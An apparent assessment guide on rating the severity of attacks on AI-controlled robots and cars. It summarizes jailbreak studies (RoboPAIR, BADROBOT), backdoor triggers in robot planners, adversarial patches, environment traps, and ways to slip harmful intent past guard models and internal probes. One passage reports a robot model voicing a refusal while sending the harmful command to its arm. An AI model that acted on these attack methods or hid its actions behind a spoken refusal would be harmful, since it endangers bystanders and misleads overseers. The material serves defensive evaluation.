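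An approval step deserves credit if the reviewer can see what the action would do, can check this without relying on the model's explanation, and has the time and authority to refuse. Requests must also be rare enough that people keep reading them. The most detailed of four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows the reviewer the action's details, the relevant policy, the earlier steps the action builds on and the combined consequence. Such a screen is most useful when each step looks harmless and only the sequence is dangerous.

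The best evidence of how well a human check works comes from mixing known dangerous requests with ordinary ones and counting the refusals. If people performed like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would let through about 86 in 100 dangerous requests, so the check should reduce the estimated likelihood by no more than about 14%. It should lower the severity only if it prevents the worst outcome. A pharmacist who must approve every prescription and reliably refuses fatal doses might do that, but an "Allow" button that people press by habit does not.

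### When the reader is the victim

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits claim that chatbots have contributed to deaths and injuries. Most of these cases involve no attacker, but an attacker could try to produce the same advice by planting instructions in a chatbot's sources.

Some cases concern medical advice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted in late October that no court had tested the claim that the schedule contributed to her death. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a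 massive pulmonary embolism.

Other cases concern suicide and mental health. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers a Canadian mother's suit. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and delusions.

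These are all allegations from one side's complaints, and even a settlement would not establish what caused a death. A court would have to consider what the person would have done without the chatbot, which is the same comparison needed to measure uplift.

An assessor can still use the cases without deciding who is right. Stopping an anti-seizure drug can kill, whatever a jury concludes about one patient, so death is a credible worst outcome of an attack that advises it. The suits can't show how often such advice causes harm, because they include no count of the people who received similar advice and were unharmed. But Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. If an attack reached all of them and seriously harmed one in a million, it would harm more than 700 people.

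The availability of the same information online is a poor reason to lower the rating of these attacks. Unlike a website with the same dangerous advice, an AI system can answer a frightened person's follow-up questions and adapt the advice to them.

### How developers grade jailbreaks

Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor adds up scores on four axes:

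- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. A jailbreak scores lower on this axis if it produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones are effective. Assessors can raise the final level, for example if no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it.

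Capability gain is a useful measure of uplift, but the last two axes mostly measure likelihood. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores lower on discoverability than the same technique posted on a forum, although it would do the same damage in an attacker's hands. Anyone who treats the CJS level as severity and then multiplies it by likelihood will therefore count secrecy twice. None of the axes directly measures how many people could be hurt, how badly, or whether the harm is reversible, even though Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes sabotage of power, water and medical devices.

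Bug bounties put more weight on whether a jailbreak can be reused. Anthropic seeks "universal" jailbreaks that work reliably whatever the question. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 asked for a single prompt that would defeat the safeguards on all five test questions, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. A prompt that works on all five is a more serious failure of the safeguards than one that works once, but the test does not measure whether a novice could use the answers. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a broader program that accepts reports of misuse that could lead to "tangible harm," even without a conventional security flaw.

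Payments are an even rougher guide to severity. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its internal parameters. Extracting the parameters may be harder and worth more to the buyer, but getting past the guardrails could hurt someone sooner.

Developers also have an interest in the severity grade. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that labs listen to the safety organization FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, set their own timelines for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI and so has a stake too. If a report names the likely reader of the output, what that person would do and the measured uplift, both sides can at least argue about those specifics rather than a single number.

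## Establishing what an attacker can make the machine do

No one reads the AI's output and decides whether to act on it, so the harm a hijacked machine can do depends on how precisely the attacker can steer it. Distinguishing four levels of attacker control helps in rating severity.

| Level | What the attacker decides | Evidence that a system belongs here | Access the attacker typically needs | How long the effect lasts |
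|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | When the machine stops working | It finishes tasks normally but not under attack | Something the machine sees, hears or reads | Until someone removes the cause |
| Random disturbance | That the machine goes wrong, but not how | Its movements depart from the correct ones in no chosen direction | An image or object in the camera's view | While the camera can see it |
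| One prepared action | When or where one act, chosen in advance, happens | The same act follows the same trigger repeatedly, and rarely happens without it | Influence over training, or access to the room | Until someone replaces the model or tidies the room |
| Free choice | The goal or the movements, within the machine's abilities | It carries out many different acts of the attacker's choosing | A way to instruct the machine, or to design what it sees | As long as that access lasts |

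An assessor should place a system at the highest level that someone has demonstrated on it with access a real attacker could obtain. If nobody has tested a higher level, the assessor should note that, because an untested attack may still work. The levels rank the attacker's control rather than the resulting harm. Stopping a ventilator can kill the patient, while free control of a robot vacuum cleaner may do little more than scuff furniture.

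Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access is realistic for any robot that runs a model anyone can download.

### Stopping and random disturbance

Li and colleagues include attacks that freeze a robot in their survey of VLA threats. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, accidentally found a related weakness. They took simple kitchen instructions, such as turning on a stove, and added a sentence giving the user's reason. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two VLAs they tested, completed the task in 19 of 20 runs without the added sentence and in none of 560 runs with it, even when the reason was harmless. The model's training had paired each task with one fixed wording, so it could not handle a longer one.

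Anyone able to add a sentence to this model's instructions could therefore keep it from finishing its work, but the arm would not necessarily stand still. The researchers recorded a failure when the arm had not completed the task within 300 steps, and it could have kept moving throughout. An assessor has to find out what the machine does instead of its task before treating a "stop" as harmless.

An adversarial patch in the camera's view can disturb a robot's movements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes an attacker who creates such a patch using a public VLA and recordings of various robot tasks. The attacker designs the patch to push the model's movements as far as possible from the correct ones, without aiming for any particular wrong movement. The same patch can disrupt tasks the attacker knew nothing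 about.

The patch seems to confuse the model about where its own arm is, as if a second robot had appeared in the picture. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports an attack that deliberately causes this confusion by hiding the real arm from the model and substituting a false one. Across 12 models, tasks failed 63.68% of the time on average, compared with about 18% to 21% for the earlier attacks in the same comparison.

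Even so, the attacker gains little control. The robot may miss its grasp or sweep a glass bottle off the counter, and the attacker can't choose which. The effect should end soon after the patch leaves the camera's view, although a robot that plans several movements from one image will finish those first.

### One prepared action

With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the harmful act before the victim uses the model. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, tested such an attack on robot planners at Binghamton University. They assumed a common arrangement, in which a large language model runs on a central server and a small set of extra parameters adapts it to one robot's job. The attacker can't access the server or the robot, but can plant the backdoor by supplying training data for the extra parameters or by getting into the process that tunes them. A secret word in an instruction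 then makes the planner produce the attacker's plan.

The researchers tried two trigger words on each of seven language models. With a trigger present, the models produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, they behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. The backdoor remains until someone replaces the tampered parameters.

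Those success rates count written plans, which can fail when carried out. When the researchers ran ordinary plans from five of the tampered models in a household simulator, the plans achieved their goals 44.5% to 70.7% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also had a real robot arm carry out one harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, which shows that the act is possible but not how often it would succeed.

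A poorly designed backdoor can also activate by accident, and the likelihood rating should account for this. When the team chose ten trigger words by older methods, other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method cut this to 2.5%.

Several of the same researchers worked on a defense, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to judge whether a robot's plan is safe. The researchers wrote 91 harmful behaviors, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave, and hid them in ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five innocent steps separated the harmful ones. Six models first read each plan in one go. At least 90% of their alarms were correct, but the share of malicious plans they caught ranged from 50.7% to 95.5%.

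PROTEA leaves irrelevant objects out of the scene description, then checks the plan step by step, tracking what has changed. This helped the three judges that had missed the most attacks. For the three better judges, it mainly added false alarms. For example, the share of Grok-3-mini's alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. These judges treated harmless steps, such as approaching a trash can, as signs of an attack. In a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless, an even larger share of alarms would be false.

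All six judges had the most trouble with plans to throw away something important, such as keys or a phone. The method also needs a readable plan, which many VLAs don't provide.

An attacker with access to the room can set up a harmful action without touching the model. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who only rearrange objects already there. The owner's own instruction then triggers the harm. A robot told to clear a desk, for example, might remove a box that the attacker has left holding up something heavy, which then falls. The trap lasts until the robot triggers it or someone moves the objects.

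The team built 143 scene templates, each with a safe version, a version containing a trap, and a harmless version that looked just as unusual as the trap. They tested five robot-control models, four of them vision-language-action models (VLAs). The robots caused the hazard in 83.4% of the trap scenes on average. In the harmless lookalikes the rate was never above 1.4%, so the scene's odd appearance does not explain the result. The models correctly identified the object they were meant to handle every time and carried on, usually with the same sequence of movements. People shown 30 of the scenes could tell which were hazardous with 95.7% accuracy.

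Liu and colleagues also tested two of the VLAs on physical robots, with 60 trials of each version for each model. They added a separate model, trained on their scenes, to predict the consequences of each action and block dangerous ones. This lowered the hazard rate on the physical robots by an average of 61.7 percentage points, so the undefended rate must have averaged at least 61.7%. In simulation, the hazard rate fell from 83.4% to about 7%, while the success rate in safe scenes fell from about 87% to 82%.

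### Choosing the goal

In 2024, Robey and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that attackers can choose a robot's goal. They tested RoboPAIR, an automated method that rewrites a refused request until the robot's model complies. They tried each of seven harmful goals five times on each of three systems.

| System | Attacker's access | What counted as success | Direct requests | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
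| NVIDIA Dolphins, a driving model | Full | A written plan for the dangerous maneuver | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot | Partial | The robot executed actions serving the goal | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog | Voice commands only | The robot physically carried out the action | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The goals for the two robots included blocking an emergency exit, spying on people and colliding with a person. Since the attacker could pick any of them, these results support the free-choice level, even for the robot dog, which the attacker could only talk to. They are weaker evidence about exact rates, because the tests repeated seven requests five times each instead of using 35 different requests.

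The same simple rewording succeeded in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 attempts on the three systems, so an attacker hardly needed an automated method. One designed for chatbots succeeded in only 9, 5 and 17 attempts, partly because it often produced commands that the robot did not have.

An attacker who can freely choose the machine's actions is still limited to what the machine can do. The robot dog had 24 built-in movement functions, and the attacker could only combine them. Success at "delivering a bomb" meant that the dog walked forward a meter and sat down. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the language models it used, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are long out of date. More recent models are not immune, however. In the RoboHarm tests described earlier, they refused far less often when they controlled a robot than in chat.

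In *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote a wider range of requests, 277 in total, in categories from physical harm and privacy violations to fraud and sabotage. They assumed an attacker who could only speak to the robot. With GPT-4 Turbo as the planner, direct requests led to harmful commands 25% of the time. Three kinds of attack raised the rate to between 65% and 83%.

The team then tested physical robot arms with five requests from each of seven categories, or 35 tests per attack. The arms carried out the harmful request 68.57% of the time on average, compared with 22.85% for direct requests. Attacks copied from chatbot users produced harmful commands less often than direct requests did. They clashed with the model's instructions to act as a robot assistant, and at best they tended to produce harmful words without any movement. A jailbreak that works on a chatbot is therefore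 poor evidence that the attacker could control a robot running the same model.

In some responses, the model apologized and refused in the part of its output meant for speech but included the harmful command in the part meant for the arm. An assessor who reads only the spoken reply would record a refusal, so a test has to check the commands as well.

The definition of success was also generous in places. In one household simulator, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system didn't reject the request and made any attempt to carry it out, even if it could not finish. They argued that future robots would be able to do more. This criterion is a fair way to warn about future robots, but it overstates what an attacker could make the robot do at the time.

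### Choosing the movements

An attacker may want to make a robot perform a particular movement, rather than give it a goal and let it work out the movements itself. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches that push a VLA toward a movement the attacker has chosen whenever they are in view. In one version, the attacker can inspect the VLA's parameters, while in the other, the attacker can only submit images and instructions and see which movements the VLA predicts.

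The attacker has a free choice of the robot's movement only while designing the patch. Once the patch is on the wall, it can produce only the movement it was designed for, so it counts as a prepared action. To keep choosing during the attack, the attacker needs something that can change, such as a conversation with the robot, a screen in its view or a compromised motion controller.

Choosing the robot's movements also doesn't guarantee the result the attacker wants. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that an altered movement leaves the arm and the objects in new positions, and the movements the attacker chose in advance may no longer suit them. A robot can match every target movement and still fail at the attacker's task. They got better results by updating the attack for the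 positions the robot actually reached.

When a study claims this level of control, an assessor should therefore check whether the robot finished the attacker's task. Evidence that its individual movements came close to the attacker's targets is weaker.

### Why a model that outputs only movements cannot refuse

A chatbot can refuse a request in words, but the VLAs in these studies output only movements. In *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each output is seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one to open or close it. No combination of these numbers expresses a refusal. The closest a VLA can come is to hold still or back away, which it is unlikely to do unless its training included examples. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, which mostly show tasks done successfully.

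Chen and colleagues paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that needed nearly the same movements, such as giving a baby a toy and giving a baby a knife. They trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at those, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

The team then ran one of the models on a real robot arm, using five groups of tasks with 100 trials per instruction. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In the baby task, with a soft mannequin in place of the infant, it completed the dangerous version 82% of the time and the safe version 89%. The team didn't have to trick the robot, so anyone who can give such a robot instructions can already choose any goal within its skills.

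A VLA can't refuse in words, but it can be trained to stop short of a dangerous task. Retraining the model with added examples in which the arm approached a dangerous task and then returned to a safe position reduced dangerous completions on the real arm to 0.4%. The completion rate for safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered where the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded most alike, so the model may have learned to recognize familiar patterns rather than danger.

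A robot can also fail at a dangerous task because it is clumsy. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether a robot reached the point just before the harm became irreversible, even if it didn't finish the task. When the task was to push an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA reached that point in 62% of runs and finished in 34%. Another model, VLA-Adapter, reached it in 46% and finished in 36%. NORA finished slightly less often, but a small improvement in its grip could make it the more dangerous of the two.

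OpenVLA-OFT's 560 failures in Karne and Balaji's study are another example of incompetence that looks like caution. Their other VLA, π0.5, could handle longer instructions but ignored the reasons in them. Each of five kitchen tasks came with seven harmful reasons, such as making a dog sick. Karne and Balaji worded each reason in three ways: implying the harm, stating it as a fact or announcing it outright. π0.5 completed the task in 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% of the 175 trials per wording, respectively, and in 97.1% of trials with a harmless reason.

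If the VLA can't refuse, something else has to screen the instruction. Karne and Balaji tested three guards, which are language models built to flag harmful requests. The guards caught 92% to 98% of the explicitly harmful instructions but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. Human readers recognized the intent in 82% of the implied cases. In 87% to 95% of the runs with implied harm, depending on the guard, the VLA completed the task and the guard didn't flag it.

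Making the guards more sensitive helped, but most had to flag about 10% of harmless robot instructions to stop at least half of the runs with implied harm. Someone who wants to use a robot to hurt a person may therefore get past a guard by making an ordinary request and only hinting at the purpose, or not mentioning it.

### The fading signal inside the model

The researchers also checked whether a monitor could detect harmful intent from the VLA's internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were almost perfect in the language and vision-language models from which the two VLAs were built.

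After robot training, the scores fell more for implied harm (by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in π0.5) than for blunt harm (by 0.14 and 0.03). When used as an alarm, the probe on π0.5 caught only 12% to 16% of harmful instructions.

Training is the most likely reason. A VLA that learns by imitation is rewarded for reproducing the demonstrated movements. Knowing why someone wants a stove turned on doesn't help with that, so the model can lose this information without doing worse in training. π0.5 also trained on web data, which may be why it kept more of the signal for blunt requests.

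This explanation is uncertain. The model may still contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't read, or in a part the researchers didn't search. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.97 or higher, so the original signal may have partly reflected vocabulary. Both VLAs had also trained specifically on the test's kitchen tasks, and more varied robot training might do less damage. For now, an assessor shouldn't assume that a VLA retains the caution of the language model inside it.

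### What a success rate counts

*VLA-Hijack* counts an attack as successful when the robot fails at its task, so its 63.68% success rate could consist entirely of harmless missed grasps. Robey and colleagues told the robot dog to collide with a person and counted the attack as successful when it physically did so, which happened in all five attempts. These attacks would deserve different severity ratings even if their success rates were identical.

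Even within one study, the rate can change with the definition. Liu and colleagues report that robots caused the hazard in 83.4% of trap scenes. Their "attack success rate" counts only matched pairs in which the robot also completed the safe version without harm, and it averages 74.0% across the five models. The 74.0% figure is better evidence that the attacker caused the harm, while the 83.4% figure is closer to what people in the room would experience.

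A useful test record includes the number of trials, the access the attacker had, what counted as success, and the worst act the machine performed. The severity rating should start from that act and consider what an attacker with the same control could make the machine do where it works.

RoboPAIR's collision tests show why a severity rating needs this step as well as the success rate. The driving model produced plans to hit pedestrians in five out of five attempts, the same score as the robot dog. A car that carried out such a plan could kill several people, while the dog would probably leave bruises. The car attack therefore deserves the higher severity rating. Nobody has shown it working on a moving car, but that affects only the likelihood.

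## Testing the attack on the whole machine

An attack may make a driving model plan a path that would hit a pedestrian, but whether the car does so also depends on its tracking software, other sensors, planner and brakes. An assessor therefore needs to see what the whole machine does under attack.

### How an error disappears or grows

If an attack makes a car's camera model miss a stop sign in one image, the model may still recognize the sign in the next image, a fraction of a second later. Tracking software also keeps the sign on its list for a while after the model stops detecting it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, which deletes an object only after six missed images in a row. The chance of missing any particular six in a row is one in a million if an attack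 hides the sign in 10% of images at random, and 89% if it hides the sign in 98% of them.

Other sensors help with some errors. Radar may still detect a pedestrian the camera model misses, but it can't read a speed limit sign. The planner may slow the car at an intersection whether or not the camera model detects a sign.

Timing matters because a heavy machine can't stop instantly. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs about 15 meters to stop. If the camera model misses a pedestrian at 40 meters but detects them at 25 meters, the car still stops in time. If the pedestrian is 15 meters away and the error delays braking by half a second, the car hits them at about 20 mph.

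Errors can also build on each other. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that looks different from each angle. As a car approached it, the car's estimate of the object's position was off by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 meters. The software might have ignored a single error of 0.31 meters, but because the error kept growing in one direction, the object seemed to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

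Later parts of the system can worsen the effects of an attack even when they work as designed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that false readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, led correctly working controllers to brake late, brake unnecessarily or switch back and forth.

### Running a closed-loop test

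In an open-loop test, researchers feed a model recorded images and score its outputs, which have no effect on the next image. For example, in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four models classified photographs of an altered speed limit sign, taken from 76 to 458 centimeters away. They got 6 of 16 right with ordinary training and 12 of 16 with the training the paper proposes. A car traveling at the posted 35 mph would cross that range in a quarter of a second. The result may help an engineer choose a model, but it doesn't show what a car would do.

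A closed-loop test takes more work:

1. Define the harm as an event that someone can measure, such as the car crossing the stop line or the gripper touching a hand.
2. Assemble the full system, with the tracking, planning, control and safeguard settings it has in use. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, warns that researchers often simplify these parts, and that even simple error-tolerance features change the outcome.
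3. Run the machine without the attack, then with a harmless lookalike. Otherwise the assessor can't tell how much the attack contributed.
4. Apply the attack and continue until the machine reaches a safe state or the harm occurs. Stopping at the planned path isn't enough. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), a driving model planned to swerve away from a hostile vehicle and still collided with it.
5. Vary the speed, distance, lighting and starting position, and repeat each condition. Ten harmless runs in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with harm in about a quarter of all runs.
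6. Repeat the worst cases on the real machine, with dummies or soft targets in place of people.

The record should contain physical quantities as well as a count of successes.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Impact speed | Speed relative to the person or object at contact | Largely determines the energy of a collision |
| Contact force | Peak force and its duration, from a sensor in the dummy | Allows comparison with injury thresholds |
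| Distance to people | Smallest gap during the run | Reveals near misses |
| Time to collision | Gap divided by closing speed, so 20 meters at 10 meters per second is 2 seconds | Shows how long anyone has to react |
| Braking and turning | Acceleration and turning rate | Can injure passengers without a collision |
| Time to a safe state | From the first wrong movement to the end of the danger | Shows how long people remain at risk |

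*RiskStage* (2026) also checks jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes.

A combined score can hide the worst outcome. *AD²* (2026) uses a common driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway.

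### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues were among the first to test road-sign attacks on a complete driving system. They filmed altered stop signs at nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 meters and measured how often four image models recognized them. They then applied those recognition rates in a driving simulator with tracking, planning and braking.

The five attacks had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% against the image models alone. But none made the car cross the stop line at 25 to 35 mph in conditions where it stopped correctly for an unaltered sign.

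The 71.2% figure was misleading because it averaged all nine distance ranges, including five at which the model couldn't recognize an unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would score 66.4%. For another attack, the range that mattered was 15 to 20 meters, just before a car at 30 mph had to brake. The model still recognized the altered sign in 90.4% of images at that range, so the tracker never lost it.

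The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where the car decides whether to brake. Against one model, the average success rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 35 mph rose from zero in ten runs to ten in ten. The original attacks had failed because they worked at the wrong distances, so their failure was poor evidence that the car was safe.

The pattern was similar for clothing designed to hide a pedestrian from the camera model. The original design led to collisions in about 47% of runs and the redesigned one in about 82%. With the original design and the newest of the three models tested, the collision rate was 0% at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph. A higher speed makes this attack more likely to succeed and the impact worse.

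These image models are now old, and the simulator dropped detections at random. On a real road, missed detections may come in clusters, which would make a tracker more likely to lose a sign. The simulation could therefore have understated the danger.

### Stop signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs using public image models. They tried 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, and ran each one three times.

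The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while attacks with rates of 18.9% and 46.1% each fooled one car's stop-sign display every time.

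Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even when it was shown for one second and then hidden for a minute. This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working all ten times. A fake sign that fools the car just 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once.

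However, memory can't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' image models probably mattered too.

The tests took place at 5 mph on a parking structure, and an attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign. The results are good evidence that attacks don't transfer reliably between cars, but they don't show whether any car would have failed to brake, so they can't establish how severe a crash would be.

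### Newer driving results

Recent experiments suggest that an attack needs to last long enough for the vehicle to respond. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put altered flower prints on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA driving simulator to make a driving model detect a stop sign. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, although the model detected more stop signs than it did with plain shirts. Two pedestrians walking alongside the car, each wearing half of the print, brought it to a full stop in five of ten runs.

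The unaltered flower print also stopped the car in three of ten runs, and plain shirts did so in one. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance. The evidence about movement is stronger. Across all seven shirt combinations, walking pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs and standing pairs in none of 70. An unnecessary stop on a slow road would usually cause only a delay, though another car might hit the stopped car from behind.

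*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a more persistent attack, in which a vehicle drove ahead of the victim and changed the pattern it displayed as the victim responded. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The harm might then be a robbery or kidnapping rather than a crash. The physical test used only a small model car, so it's uncertain how well the attack would work in traffic.

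Attacks that need only a printed pattern are easier to carry out but tend to do less harm. In *Off the Rails* (2026), digital changes to the camera images produced a collision rate of 38.4% in a driving benchmark, compared with 13.6% for a patch in the scene. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who can't get into the car's computer. On one recorded drive, a random pattern scored 100% "attack success" against one model without changing its collision rate.

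### A hazard in the robot's path

Robot arms also need closed-loop tests, including for attacks that change only the objects around the arm, as in the earlier EnvTrap scenes. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a hazardous object in simulated scenes where six VLAs were doing ordinary tabletop tasks. The instruction stayed the same, and the robot could still complete the task safely. If the robot avoided the hazard, a program moved the object and tried again, up to ten times.

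The researchers defined three kinds of safety cost. The examples below are invented.

| Safety cost | Definition | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A single action or state is unsafe | The gripper closes on a knife blade | Over 95% |
| Cumulative | An event happens more often than a set limit | The arm repeatedly knocks a glass bottle | 88.9% |
| Conditional | One event makes a later event unsafe | The robot turns on a burner, then puts a cloth on it | 66.1% |

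The attack's average success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. In most unsafe runs, the robot was completing or attempting its task, so the results don't just reflect random movement. Robots that were better at ordinary tasks were often more dangerous under attack. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and the attack succeeded against it 64.9% of the time, while the figures for OpenVLA-OFT were 97.1% and 90.5%.

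The success rates are high partly because of the search for a position that worked. When the researchers replayed the finished scenes once on the models they were designed for, the hazard occurred in 45.9% to 70.5% of trials. These lower rates better indicate how often an attacker with only one attempt would succeed.

The team also ran two of the models on real robot arms. They put a knife on an object the robot had to pick up, or placed cups in its way. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

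To prevent such accidents, the researchers trained a guard to monitor π0's internal activity and stop the robot when the risk score rose too high. On familiar tasks, the guard cut the attack's success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%, but also lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. On two tasks left out of its training, it cut the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 46.7% and lowered ordinary task success by ten points. The guard makes harm less likely, but the same unsafe acts still occurred in many runs, so an assessor shouldn't lower the severity rating on this evidence.

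### What a simulator can't establish about injury

The RedVLA simulations record whether a violation happened, such as the gripper touching a knife, but not how deep a cut would be. A good simulator can estimate where a machine will move and how fast it will hit something. To predict a broken finger, it would also need a tested model of the hand and a model of how people move when a machine surprises them.

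The physical robot trials show that robot arms will pick up a real knife, but no person or dummy was in their path. An assessor can use the trials as evidence of a dangerous movement, then measure the movement's speed and force on an instrumented dummy. The assessor can then use injury data to estimate the likely wound from those measurements.

A harmless result in simulation may also depend on a wrong assumption. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car from the earlier example needs 30 meters instead of 15 to stop from 30 mph. Li and colleagues list transfer from simulation to real robots as an open problem for VLA safety. Simulation is still valuable for finding dangerous cases because it can test a new attack without endangering pedestrians.

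### Bounding the attacks nobody has tried

Tests show harm that somebody has managed to cause, so they set a lower limit on severity. For some machines, engineers can also calculate an upper limit from the reachable set, which contains all the states, such as positions, speeds or water levels, that an attacker can force the machine into without detection. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) defines this set for attacks on sensors. A state is in the set at a given time if some sequence of false readings, together with normal disturbances, can bring the machine there without ever setting off the alarm.

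A cart on a rail makes a simple example. Let *x* be its distance in centimeters from where it should be. At each step, the controller removes 20% of the error. The attacker falsifies the position reading, which pushes the cart by an amount *d*, and a push of more than 1 centimeter sets off an alarm. Ignoring other disturbances, the cart moves as follows:

*x*(next) = 0.8 × *x*(now) + *d*, with *d* between −1 and 1

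If the attacker always pushes as hard as possible in one direction, the cart is off by 1 centimeter after one step, 1.8 after two and 2.44 after three. After *k* steps, the reachable set runs from −5(1 − 0.8^*k*) to 5(1 − 0.8^*k*), so the error never exceeds 5 centimeters. An undetected attack of this kind therefore cannot crush a worker's hand 8 centimeters away, and the assessor can leave that injury out of the rating for such attacks. The cart could reach a hand 4 centimeters away, so in that case the injury stays in the rating even if the worst attack tested moved the cart only 3 centimeters.

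The limit depends on the alarm and the controller. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares detectors by plotting the largest undetected deviation against the time between false alarms. If the cart's owner doubles the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, the limit rises to 10 centimeters, far enough to reach the hand. A controller that removes half the error at each step would lower the original limit to 2 centimeters. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes how to redesign controllers to shrink the reachable set.

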